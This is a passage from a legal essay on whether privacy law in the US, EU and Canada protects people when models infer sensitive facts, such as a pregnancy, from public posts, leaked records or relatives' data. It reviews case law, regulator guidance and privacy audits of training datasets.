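People who have sued AI developers directly over scraped data have achieved little so far. Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023) reports that sixteen plaintiffs accused OpenAI in 2023 of scraping private information from hundreds of millions of internet users, then dropped the case within months. A similar suit against OpenAI and Microsoft ran to 204 pages. The judge dismissed it because the complaint was so long and full of distractions that he could hardly assess the claims, Brittain (2024) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*. He allowed the plaintiffs to try again, but a defence lawyer's profile on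 Inside Class Actions lists the suit as defeated. Two weeks after the dismissal, another judge cited it when dismissing a case against Google, according to Konnath (2024) in *Google Gets Tweaked AI Data-Scraping Complaint Axed*.

The plaintiffs in the OpenAI cases never got a ruling on whether public posts keep any protection against training, so these outcomes are weak evidence either way. They do suggest that it is hard to write a good complaint about a training set that nobody outside the company can see. Meta is using this difficulty as a defence in a BIPA case about Facebook and Instagram photographs. It argues that the plaintiffs can't show it used their particular pictures, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*.

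Suits over private data avoid the problem of public exposure but have met other obstacles. A LinkedIn customer who accused the company of disclosing private messages for AI training dropped the case after nine days, after LinkedIn had said the case had no merit, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit alleging that Google's Gemini assistant had tracked people's emails and chats, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. They had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. A Facebook user who said Meta had secretly captured his voiceprint lost because he had agreed to its use of his data when he signed up, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*.

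Wiretapping claims have had somewhat more success. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a California case against Invoca, whose software records calls to businesses and analyses them with AI, including to detect callers' feelings. The judge let the case proceed because Invoca was a third party that could use the conversations for its own purposes. But an Illinois judge dismissed a similar claim under the federal Wiretap Act because the AI analysis was part of the phone service the company provided.

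The Invoca case treats AI analysis of what people say as part of the wrong, which is what Ruth needs. But that claim depends on someone listening in on a private conversation. The federal Act expressly allows anyone to access electronic communications that are readily accessible to the general public, so the Act could protect Ruth's private messages but not her posts.

### Is an inference speech?

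Companies that analyse public data can also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits all of these laws. Their main authority is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale of records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, and barred drug companies from using them for marketing without the doctor's consent. The Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three, stating that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". But Vermont had let many others use the same records, and the Court suggested that a law allowing disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances would have been a different case.

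In *Is Data Speech?* (2014), Jane Bambauer argues that freedom of speech would be worth little without the freedom to learn things to speak about, and that people increasingly learn by collecting and analysing data. Courts should therefore require a good justification when a government restricts data because of what someone might learn from it, as they would for other restrictions on speech. On this view, a law that forbade anyone to deduce a pregnancy from public posts would restrict thinking about published words, and it would seem to apply to a midwife as much as to a company.

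Clearview made a similar argument, and two trial judges rejected it, a state judge in the ACLU case in 2021 and a federal judge in the class actions in 2022. Both accepted that making face templates had something to do with speech, but they applied a moderately demanding test because BIPA regulates how companies obtain biometric data, not what message they express. They found that the law passed, given the state's interest in letting people control data they can never change. Both cases then settled, and the Seventh Circuit's 2026 decision concerned only the class-action settlement.

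Their answer would be hard to apply to Ruth, because "this woman is pregnant" is a statement about the world, while a face template is a string of numbers that means nothing to a reader. A ban on inferring pregnancy would restrict a conclusion because of its subject, and courts are usually more suspicious of such rules than of rules about method. California's approach is safer in this respect because it lets the firm draw the conclusion but requires the firm to show it to Ruth. A duty to disclose can also raise a free-speech question, but courts are generally more tolerant of rules that make businesses state facts.

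The firm's defence is also weaker when it sells a report to one employer. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building company was bankrupt. The Supreme Court allowed damages under a less demanding standard than it applies to speech on public matters, and the lead opinion stressed that the report interested only the agency and a few customers. So the small audience probably defeats Ruth's claim for public disclosure, but it also makes laws that regulate the sale of the report easier to justify.

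## What does data protection law in Europe and Canada say?

Suppose now that Ruth lives in Vienna, and the same screening firm tells her employer that she is probably pregnant. Under the GDPR, the firm has to justify what it did with information about her, and Ruth does not have to show that she kept anything private. The fact that she published the posts is not enough to justify the firm's actions. It matters mainly in weighing her interests against the firm's, and when the firm uses data about her health.

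### Public data is still personal data

Unlike California law, the GDPR has no general exemption for publicly available information. In *Satamedia* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice rejected such an exemption under an earlier law. A Finnish company had printed the incomes of about 1.2 million people, taken from public tax records, and a sister company let customers look them up by text message. The Court held that data protection law applied, because exempting everything already published would largely deprive the law of its effect.

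A conclusion about someone can also be personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his marked exam script, and the Court held that the examiner's comments were the trainee's personal data because opinions and assessments count if they relate to a person. On that reasoning, "probably pregnant" is Ruth's personal data even though the firm produced it. She can ask for a copy and have it corrected if it is wrong. She doesn't have to show that she owns it, a requirement that was the weak point in Tanner's proposal for the Fourth Amendment.

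The law can also still cover Ruth's posts if she writes under a pseudonym. Data is personal if someone could identify the individual by means they are reasonably likely to use, so the GDPR covers more text as models get better at identifying authors. In the United States, better models may instead weaken protection by reducing the privacy that people can reasonably expect.

The GDPR binds companies and most public bodies, while a separate EU directive covers the police. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so it might not cover a former boyfriend who ran a model on Ruth's posts out of curiosity, at least until he published the result.

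### The three-part test for scraping

An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Consent is the best known, but it can rarely justify scraping, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted on 7 July 2026, explain that people don't consent to scraping for a specific purpose by putting data on a page open to everyone. A website's failure to block scrapers isn't consent either. Kerr, by contrast, defends the American third-party doctrine by treating disclosure itself as a form of consent.

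Companies that scrape usually rely on "legitimate interest" instead. This ground has three conditions:

1. The company pursues an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. It needs the personal data for that purpose, and nothing less intrusive would work equally well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest.

An AI developer can meet the first condition fairly easily, since the EDPB accepts that building a chatbot to assist users may be a legitimate interest. On the second, the regulators expect developers to narrow what they collect and to consider artificial or pseudonymised data, though they don't object to large training sets as such.

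The third condition is the hardest to predict. The EDPB counts it against the developer that people lose control over what they posted and that data is difficult to delete from a trained model. It also counts the risk that a model could combine training data about one person with data about others to infer more about that person. And it is concerned that people will censor themselves because a model, especially one with web search, might identify those "who intended to express themselves anonymously". So the risk that someone will unmask Ruth counts in her favour even if the developer has no interest in who she is.

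The balance also depends on what people could reasonably expect. Under the GDPR, this is one factor among several, whereas under the similarly worded *Katz* test in American courts, a person without a reasonable expectation of privacy usually has no claim. The EDPB accepts that people who make something visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to use it, but not that they expect every use, by every company, of every kind of data.

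In two of the EDPB's examples, whether users can reasonably expect developers to train models on their content depends on the website. They can if the platform is freely accessible, doesn't prohibit scraping and tells them that their content may be scraped, but not if it blocks scrapers and announces that nobody may use its users' data for AI. Ruth's protection against training thus depends partly on her forum's choices, and a platform might weaken it by warning her often enough. The EDPB counters that informing people of a use isn't enough, by itself, to make them expect it, though its first example comes close to implying that it is.

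The draft covers only private organisations that scrape outside sources to train generative AI, so it doesn't cover the screening firm. The firm still has to meet the same three conditions, and it would probably fail because it used Ruth's complaints about a tram to tell her employer something she had not told anyone on the forum. The firm must also normally inform people when it obtains data about them from elsewhere. According to the EDPB, a developer that scrapes twenty years of forum posts without names may publish a general notice instead, because contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. The firm can't rely on this exception once it knows Ruth's name and where she works.

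### Sensitive facts that someone could deduce

The GDPR is stricter about special category data, which includes data on health, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Organisations may not use it unless a specific exception applies, and they also need an ordinary legal ground. Ruth never mentioned a pregnancy, so this rule would protect her only if it covers inferred facts.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) that personal data is sensitive if it can reveal sensitive information through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, including his partner's name, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers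 can usually tell from it whether someone is in a same-sex relationship. The Court reasoned that a narrower definition of sensitive data would defeat the purpose of giving it extra protection.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn it. Ruth would keep her claim even if the model's inference were wrong, whereas the American tort of public disclosure covers only true statements. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy as data about the customers' health, even though a customer might have been buying for somebody else.

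Under this case law, Ruth's post about the syrup and the hour's wait is arguably health data before any model has read it. The American approach is almost the reverse. All nine Justices agreed in *Kyllo* that an inference by itself is not a search, whereas in *OT* the possibility of an inference was enough to change the legal status of the data.

*OT* sets no obvious limit on when possible inferences make data sensitive. Inferring someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name takes one short step, but a capable model might infer ethnic origin or politics from a few hundred posts about everyday topics. If every such collection is sensitive, much ordinary use of text becomes unlawful unless an exception applies, including using a forum's archive to research local dialects. The Court has not said how many steps an inference can involve, or how likely its conclusion must be, for the data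 to count as sensitive. It will probably have to set a limit, because models keep expanding what people can infer.

### What a person has manifestly made public

One exception in the GDPR allows organisations to use special category data that the person has "manifestly made public". This exception is the closest the GDPR comes to a rule that exposure removes protection.

The Court interpreted the exception strictly in *Bundeskartellamt*. For it to apply, a person must have intended to publish the data and must have done so by a clear act. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta combining Facebook accounts with records of what users did on other websites and apps, including dating sites and political parties' sites. According to LexisNexis' *Schrems v Meta (CJEU)* (2025), the Court held that people do not manifestly publish anything just by visiting a site. Clicking a "like" or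 "share" button isn't enough either, unless the user has first chosen, knowing the facts, to make the information accessible to an unlimited number of people.

*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024) concerned what happens after someone has made that choice. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, but Meta tracked his visits to other sites, including some for gay readers, and he received advertisements aimed at gay men. At a public panel discussion in Vienna in February 2019, he mentioned that he was gay in order to criticise how Facebook handled such data. The organisers streamed the discussion and later released it as a podcast and on YouTube. The court had to decide whether his statement authorised Meta to use what it knew about his orientation.

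The Court began with "data minimisation", the principle that a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose, whether or not that data is public. It found that keeping users' data for advertising without a time limit was a disproportionate interference with their rights, and that collecting everything regardless of its nature was also unlawful. According to noyb's *CJEU* (2024), a statement from the campaign group that Schrems founded, this limit applies even to users who have agreed to personalised advertising.

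The judges then considered the panel discussion. Anyone could get a ticket while seats lasted, and far more people could watch the stream or the recording. In a passage quoted by datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, the judges concluded that Schrems may well have manifestly made his sexual orientation public, even though he mentioned it only to make a point about Facebook. They left the Austrian court to check the facts.

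But his statement did not remove protection from other data about his sexual orientation, because exceptions to the prohibition must be read narrowly. Publishing such a fact is also not consent to a company's use of other data about it. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), the publication "does not authorise the processing of other personal data" on that subject. Meta could not rely on the panel to justify collecting and analysing his visits to other websites.

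So the Court applied the exception to particular pieces of data, not to the facts they reveal. Although Schrems had said publicly that he was gay, Meta's records that pointed to the same conclusion were still protected. An American court that asked whether his orientation was private would have found little left to protect. The distinction makes sense because the records could reveal much more than his statement did, such as which sites he read and when. Without it, as his lawyer Katharina Raabe-Stuppnig pointed out, people would lose their data protection as soon as they publicly criticised a violation of it.

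datenrecht.ch objects to the Court's first reason, calling it "dogmatic nonsense" to read exceptions narrowly when courts should just interpret them by the usual methods. That is a fair complaint about the method, but the result doesn't depend on it. The exception covers data that the person made public, and Schrems had not published his browsing history on any reading of those words.

noyb goes too far in the other direction when it describes the ruling as limiting public data to the purpose for which the person published it. Schrems had argued for that, but the Court answered by interpreting the exception for special category data. The GDPR does have a separate principle of purpose limitation, which restricts later uses that are incompatible with the purpose for which an organisation collected the data. Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court in the case, relied on it. According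 to Mondaq, Rantos thought that publication turns sensitive data into ordinary data, which a company may then use only with a legal ground and within that principle.

### Does Schrems protect what a model deduces?

Ruth's position is better than Schrems's in that she never announced the fact. It is worse in that the firm profiled her using only what she had posted, whereas Meta got its other data by tracking Schrems around the web. The Court did not decide whether a company may deduce something new from a public statement itself.

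The firm could also use *OT* against Ruth. If her post about the clinic is health data because a reader can deduce a pregnancy from it, the firm could argue that she deliberately made health data public. This is the European version of the midwife argument. It has some merit, and it should probably succeed when a post makes the conclusion obvious.

It is less convincing when the conclusion takes a model and several months of posts to reach. *Bundeskartellamt* requires the person to have intended to make the data public, with knowledge of the facts. Ruth intended to publish a complaint about waiting, and may not have known that the syrup pointed to a particular test. She had also taken care not to publish anything about a named woman. The firm sold the statement that this employee is probably pregnant, which appears nowhere in what she made public. *Schrems* suggests that a company's permission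 covers only the data she actually released. A court that followed this reasoning would protect the inference, but the Court of Justice has not yet ruled this way on a model that works from public posts alone.

Winning this argument would exempt the firm only from the special prohibition. The firm would still have to pass the three-part test, so Ruth has a good case in Vienna whatever a court decides about the exception.

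### Sensitive data in a training set

AI developers scrape information about millions of people's health, politics and religion without looking for it. In *Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that when a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them, processing the whole set is prohibited if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. Applied literally, that might make it unlawful to train a model on the open web.

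The EDPB looks to *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), a case about search engines, for a possible limit on the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages that revealed information such as their politics or criminal convictions. Google can't check every web page before listing it. The Court held that the prohibition applied to Google, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so Google had to examine a link when the person concerned asked.

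In the draft guidelines, the regulators allow developers to use this reasoning only under narrow conditions. The scraping must resemble a search engine's activity in relevant ways. The developer must collect sensitive data only incidentally, when it gets past the developer's filters, and it must be difficult or impossible to tell in advance how much sensitive data is there. The developer must also take measures at every stage: filter sources before collecting, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds it or receives a plausible request, test the model against attempts to extract such data, and filter and monitor the model's outputs. If someone later invents a reliable way to make models unlearn particular data, the developer may have to use it.

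Lawyers for industry have had mixed reactions. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* welcomes the practical steps but warns that "the bar remains high". Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) is more critical, arguing that the EDPB admits developers may not know what they have collected and can't easily remove what a model has learned, but doesn't always adjust its demands to match. The draft supports this criticism. The regulators write that it is "not obvious" how a developer can account for the contents of such a dataset, but still insist that developers do so.

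*OT* makes the problem worse. A filter can easily find the word "pregnant", but to recognise Ruth's post about the syrup as health data, it would have to make the deduction that the law is meant to prevent, and make it about everyone on the forum. A developer that followed *OT* strictly would have to profile millions of people to protect them. The EDPB does not address this directly. Its concession for sensitive data that gets past the filters is workable only if it covers facts that nobody has yet deduced.

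The search engine analogy is also limited because Google can remove a link on request, while a developer that has finished training a model can usually only block certain outputs. Output filters would do little to protect Ruth if somebody pasted her posts into a model that wasn't trained on them. In that case, the person or company running the model for its own purposes is responsible for the inference.

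The consultation closed on 30 October 2026. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* predicts that the final version will keep the same structure, with small changes.

### Meta's win in Cologne

An earlier German ruling was more lenient toward a developer. In spring 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it, but the court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before training was due to start.

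The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no milder method would have worked as well. In balancing that interest against users' rights, they gave weight to the fact that the posts were already open to search engines, that Meta had taken steps to remove direct identifiers, and that users could object or make their posts private. They treated sensitive data that users had published about themselves in public accounts as manifestly made public. For sensitive data that users had posted about other people, they borrowed from *GC* and held that the prohibition would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data.

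The Cologne court's ruling is considerably looser than the EDPB's later draft, which requires developers to filter and delete data without waiting for requests. It is also hard to reconcile with what the Court of Justice said about mixed datasets in *Bundeskartellamt*. The Cologne court was deciding an urgent application after a summary review, so its ruling doesn't settle the point for other courts.

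The case may help Meta more than it helps developers that scrape data. Meta could notify its users in its own apps and give them a form to object. Ruth has no account with the company that scrapes her forum, so nobody will send her a form. The case also concerned what a model might learn from posts during training, and the judges did not authorize anyone to use the finished model to work out who is pregnant.

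### When a record is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. At the same July meeting, the EDPB adopted guidelines on when data counts as anonymous. According to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), this depends on context, but data may remain personal if someone can isolate one person's record, link it to other records or infer something about that person.

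The requirement that nobody can infer anything about an individual is hard to meet. Judging by Lermen and colleagues' results, the redacted interviews with scientists would not have met it. People in a dataset can also become easier to identify after its release, as Ko and colleagues found with the old Netflix ratings.

*EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC, points out that the guidelines also take account of *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment. The Court of Justice held in that case that coded comments may be personal data for the organisation that keeps the key, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying who wrote them. The same forum archive could therefore be anonymous for one company and personal data for another. A company with a strong model and web access will find it harder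 to claim that it can't identify anyone, even if it has never tried.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon make it easier to train AI on personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a new GDPR article confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing and operating AI.

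National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first explicitly opposed the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* (April 2026). The EU's data protection authorities had supported it in February, provided that it came with safeguards. The article was still missing from the Council's draft in June, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported. It was back by 21 October, and the governments adopted it as part of their negotiating position.

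*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the main terms. Companies could rely on legitimate interest instead of consent when using personal data to develop and operate AI. People would have a right to object whatever legal ground the company used. Special category data could appear in training data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The definition of personal data would stay the same, but a new article would confirm that pseudonymised data is not personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it.

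Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the law would automatically assume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, and that the promised safeguards already exist. Cornelißen, however, thinks companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because this weighing is part of the legal ground on which the article relies. This seems the more natural reading, but a company would certainly cite the new article as evidence that its interests should prevail.

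The word "operate" matters more to Ruth than the rules on training, since it could cover a company that runs a model on her posts. The limit on special category data would also help her, because a firm that asks a model whether she is pregnant isn't coming across health data incidentally.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both may be right, because Germany's objections mainly concerned other parts of the package. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it must then agree on a text with the Council.

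### Canada

Canadian privacy law is closer to Europe's than to America's, but it has an exception for public data. Companies generally need consent to collect personal information unless it is "publicly available", which regulations define narrowly by listing sources such as telephone directories, court records and publications.

Clearview AI, which had copied more than three billion photographs from the web, relied on this exception when Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated it. In February 2021 they rejected its argument, finding that social media pages are not "publications" under the regulations, which give books, magazines and newspapers as examples. They also found that no reasonable person would consider Clearview's purpose appropriate, because it amounted to mass surveillance of people who were not suspected of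 anything. Under this second finding, Clearview would have broken the law even if the photographs had counted as public.

Clearview challenged Alberta's order to stop, and in May 2025 Justice Feasby of the province's Court of King's Bench partly ruled in its favour. He accepted that the regulator had interpreted the exception reasonably. But he held that, on that interpretation, the rule violated Canada's constitutional guarantee of free expression, because it required consent for nearly any automated collection from the open web, including by ordinary search engines. He struck out the words that tied "publication" to books, magazines and newspapers, so that the term would cover whatever people have intentionally made public, such as posts without privacy settings.

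He also accepted that it was reasonable for the regulator to find that Clearview had no reasonable purpose. So in Alberta, a company may no longer need Ruth's consent to collect her public posts, but it still needs a good enough reason to use them. A search engine has a good enough reason to list her complaint about the tram. The screening firm would have to explain why it was reasonable to work out who she was and report her pregnancy to her employer.

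## What if someone else leaked, sold or posted the data?

The Alberta ruling lets companies collect what people have intentionally made public, but a lot of exposed data got onto the web in other ways. Suppose Ruth never posted on the forum. Instead, hackers steal her clinic's appointment records, which show the glucose test, and post them online. Her sister also tells her followers that she is going to be an aunt. A model could infer Ruth's pregnancy from either source.

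Every argument that Ruth gave up her privacy depends on something she did. Waiver requires an intentional choice, and the public exposure rule covers what a person "knowingly" exposes. Hunt had not abandoned his phone even though he dropped it himself. The GDPR's exception for data that someone has manifestly made public applies only if that person published it. Ruth visited a clinic and has a sister, but she did not expose the data herself. Even if she wins this argument, US courts often have other reasons to deny her protection.

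### Stolen papers in the government's hands

One reason goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). An energy group had dismissed McDowell, one of its managers, for alleged fraud. Company representatives and detectives then took over his Pittsburgh office, where someone blew open two safes and broke into his desk. The company took his papers, including private ones, and later gave the Justice Department a letter from the desk. A trial judge ordered the government to return the papers, reasoning that it should not use stolen property once the owner has asked for it back.

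The Supreme Court reversed because no official had taken part in the break-in or known about it until months later. The Court added that if someone else had still held the papers, prosecutors could have subpoenaed them. It assumed that McDowell could sue the people who had robbed him.

Justice Brandeis dissented, joined by Justice Holmes. He accepted that the Constitution might not require the government to return the papers. But a court would have made the thief return them, and he saw no reason to treat an official who knew they were stolen any better. His objection seems stronger now than in 1921, because McDowell knew whom to sue, while Ruth would probably never learn who had hacked her clinic.

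The police can also pay for stolen data. Joseph Cox reported in Vice in 2020 that the company SpyCloud was selling them access to data from hacked websites. The Fourth Amendment would apply if an agency commissioned a hack. It is much less likely to apply when an agency buys a file that someone stole a year earlier, although regular purchases may encourage more thefts.

### How far may the police look?

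*Burdeau* lets the government keep stolen papers but doesn't settle how closely the police may examine material that the thief has barely looked at. In *Jacobsen*, the damaged parcel case, the U.S. Supreme Court judged the drug agent's conduct by how far it went beyond what the Federal Express employees had already done. It did not matter whether the employees had acted reasonably. *The Private Search Doctrine After Jones*, a law journal essay, explains that under this rule even an unauthorised private search destroys the owner's reasonable expectation of privacy, so the government may repeat it.

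This limit could help people when hackers steal their data in bulk. Someone who copies ten million clinic records has read almost none of them. Ruth could compare the records to the unwatched films in *Walter v. United States*, which the FBI needed a warrant to screen. If the police ran a model on the clinic's records to find out who was pregnant, they would learn something the thief probably never knew. The government would answer that the films were still unwatched when the FBI got them, whereas anyone can read records on an open website.

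Federal appeals courts disagree about whether software can do the private searching. Google's software compares users' files with known images of child abuse. In a 2020 case, also called *United States v. Miller*, the Sixth Circuit let a detective open matching files without a warrant, though no Google employee had viewed them, because the match made it virtually certain what they contained. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit required a warrant. Ruth would have a reasonable argument even under the Sixth Circuit's approach, because copying records with a program doesn't establish what they contain.

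A leak also doesn't necessarily give the police access to the original records. In *Jacobsen*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it was not allowing warrantless searches of closed containers whenever a private person reports what is inside. The agent could look because the employees had opened the parcel and invited him to examine it. By the same reasoning, the police might be allowed to read the leaked appointments but still need legal process to get the rest of Ruth's file from the clinic.

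### Publishing what someone else stole

If a newspaper or website publishes the stolen data, the First Amendment may protect the publisher. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person had illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union during a pay dispute. One of them talked about going to school board members' homes "to blow off their front porches". Someone anonymously left the tape for a local opponent of the union, who gave it to a radio host, who played it on air. Federal law prohibited the host from disclosing the call because he had reason to know that the recording was illegal.

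The Court held by six votes to three that the First Amendment protected the broadcast, because the broadcasters had played no part in the recording, they had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call concerned a public issue. The Court reasoned that the usual way to deter illegal recording is to punish the person who does it, not someone who later publishes the recording.

*Bartnicki* gives much less protection to someone who publishes Ruth's appointments. The Court expressly left open whether the law could punish the disclosure of "domestic gossip or other information of purely private concern". Justices Breyer and O'Connor, whose votes the majority needed, stressed that the call had included a threat of physical harm. Ruth's glucose test involves no such threat and would be hard to call a public issue.

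The decision also distinguishes between disclosing information and using it. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the federal ban on disclosing the contents of an illegally intercepted call as a regulation of speech, but described the separate ban on using them as a regulation of conduct. A legislature could try to apply the same distinction to leaked data by banning companies from running models on it to profile people. Companies would argue that their profiles are speech, as companies that analyse public data already do. But the ban would at least depend on where the data came from rather than on what the model inferred.

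### Proving harm after a breach

Ruth might have a stronger claim against the clinic, which failed to protect her records. But to claim damages in federal court, she has to show that the breach caused her concrete harm. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had put false terrorist alerts in some people's files but had not sent them out. Those people argued that it might send the alerts later. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a risk of future harm was not enough for damages, although a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify an order to prevent the harm.

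This is a problem for people whose data has been stolen but not yet misused. A breach differs from TransUnion's internal files, though, because the data has reached at least one outsider who wanted it, and later courts have given weight to that difference. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit let a former employee sue after hackers posted her Social Security number and bank details on the dark web. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the Second Circuit compared the exposure of a Social Security number to hackers with the tort of public disclosure of private facts. The comparison was generous, because a few thieves are not the public at large, but the harm only had to be similar to a traditional one.

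In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), the Fourth Circuit allowed only the plaintiffs whose driving licence numbers had appeared on the dark web to sue for damages.

These cases mostly concern identity theft, where it is clear what a criminal might do with the stolen number. Ruth's injury would be harder to trace. Suppose her employer quietly decides not to renew her contract after a screening firm reports that she is probably pregnant. The firm's model could have inferred this from the clinic's records, her sister's announcement or her shopping. To blame the clinic, she would have to show that the firm wouldn't have reached its conclusion without the clinic's records. That will get harder as models get better at reaching the same conclusion from different sources. She might do better in a state court, where the federal rule on concrete harm doesn't apply, but she would usually still have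 to prove what caused her loss.

### Leaked documents in training data

Leaked records can also end up in training data, because a web scraper usually can't check whether the person described on a page agreed to its publication. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, looked for personal information in CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions that its curators assembled from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022.

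The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection in April 2025. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible names, card numbers and other identifiers. The software often mistook random digits for identity numbers, so the researchers checked flagged items by hand before counting them. They found credit cards with names and security codes, as well as driving licences, passports and Social Security numbers. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

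CVs were the researchers' best basis for an estimate. Their keyword search turned up 3,634 images that they could still download, of which 805 showed legible CVs or cover letters that did not look fake. They matched 168 of these to people with an online presence by finding at least three shared details, such as a job title and a graduation year. From this, they estimate that the whole collection contains 136,000 to 200,000 such images. The real number is probably higher, because they searched in English and left out anyone whose online profile they couldn't find.

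CommonPool's curators blurred faces to protect people. Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring missed faces in at least 100 million images, though most of those faces were small and of poor quality.

These figures don't show how much of the data was leaked. Many of the identity documents came from image-hosting sites, where the researchers could not tell whether the owner or a thief had uploaded them. They traced an image of one person's Social Security number to a social media account in that person's name. Another site held a copy, so deleting the original post would not have removed the image from the web.

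A clearer example of a leak comes from LAION-5B, an earlier collection that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to Hong and colleagues, someone found their leaked medical records in it and wanted them removed. One of LAION's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the collection contained only links to them. But anyone training a model on the collection has to download the images. Removing an image from a website also doesn't remove its caption from the collection. By 2025, about 21% of the links in the CommonPool sample no longer worked, but the captions were still there.

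The audit shows that developers can't safely assume that the person in a picture on the open web agreed to its being posted there. It did not test whether any model could reproduce what the researchers found, and nobody outside the companies knows which commercial models were trained on CommonPool.

Who made the data public matters under California's exemption for public information, which requires a business to reasonably believe that the person lawfully made the information public. Hong and colleagues argue that a leaked database posted on a forum would not qualify, which seems right. They go too far in arguing that CommonPool as a whole does not qualify because indiscriminate scraping gives a business no reasonable basis for that belief. They accept elsewhere that some of the collection comes from news sites and people's own public posts, and a company could claim the exemption for those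 parts. But a developer that can't tell a stolen passport from one its owner posted will have trouble justifying a belief that either was lawfully made public by its owner.

### What friends and relatives reveal

Some of the CVs exposed people other than the applicant by including a referee's phone number, a father's name or the dates of birth of the applicant's children. These details were written in the CVs, but models can also infer things about people whom nobody has described.

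In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) used more than 30 million posts by 13,905 Twitter users to estimate the highest accuracy any method could reach in predicting the next word a person would write. Posts by eight or nine of the person's contacts were about as useful for prediction as the person's own earlier posts. With only contacts' posts, a method could in principle reach 95% of the accuracy possible when it also had the person's own posts.

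The researchers conclude that someone could be profiled through friends even after leaving the platform. Their evidence for this is indirect, because the study measured a theoretical limit on predicting words, not success at guessing health or politics, and the people whose words it predicted were all on Twitter. *Gaydar* (2009) gives more direct evidence about a trait, sexual orientation. Jernigan and Mistree analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and found that the share of a man's friends who said they were gay strongly predicted whether he was gay himself. The data came from one campus at one time, and such a method would wrongly flag many people in a population where few have the trait. Still, a man could not prevent the inference by not disclosing his orientation.

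One sentence from Ruth's sister reveals more than these statistics could. If a wedding notice or an obituary shows that the sister has no partner and no sibling other than Ruth, the obvious inference is that Ruth or Ruth's partner is expecting a baby.

### Relatives' DNA

DNA makes this kind of exposure even harder to avoid, because relatives share it even if they have never met. Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, used data on 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They estimated that a search for a person of European descent would find a third cousin (someone who shares a pair of great-great-grandparents) or closer relative about 60% of the time.

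A match with a distant cousin doesn't identify anyone by itself, so an investigator has to build family trees and narrow down the candidates. In the researchers' calculation, such a match leaves about 850 possible people. Knowing where the target lives to within 100 miles rules out 57% of them, knowing their age to within five years rules out 91% of the rest, and knowing their sex halves the number again:

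850 × 0.43 × 0.09 × 0.5 ≈ 16.

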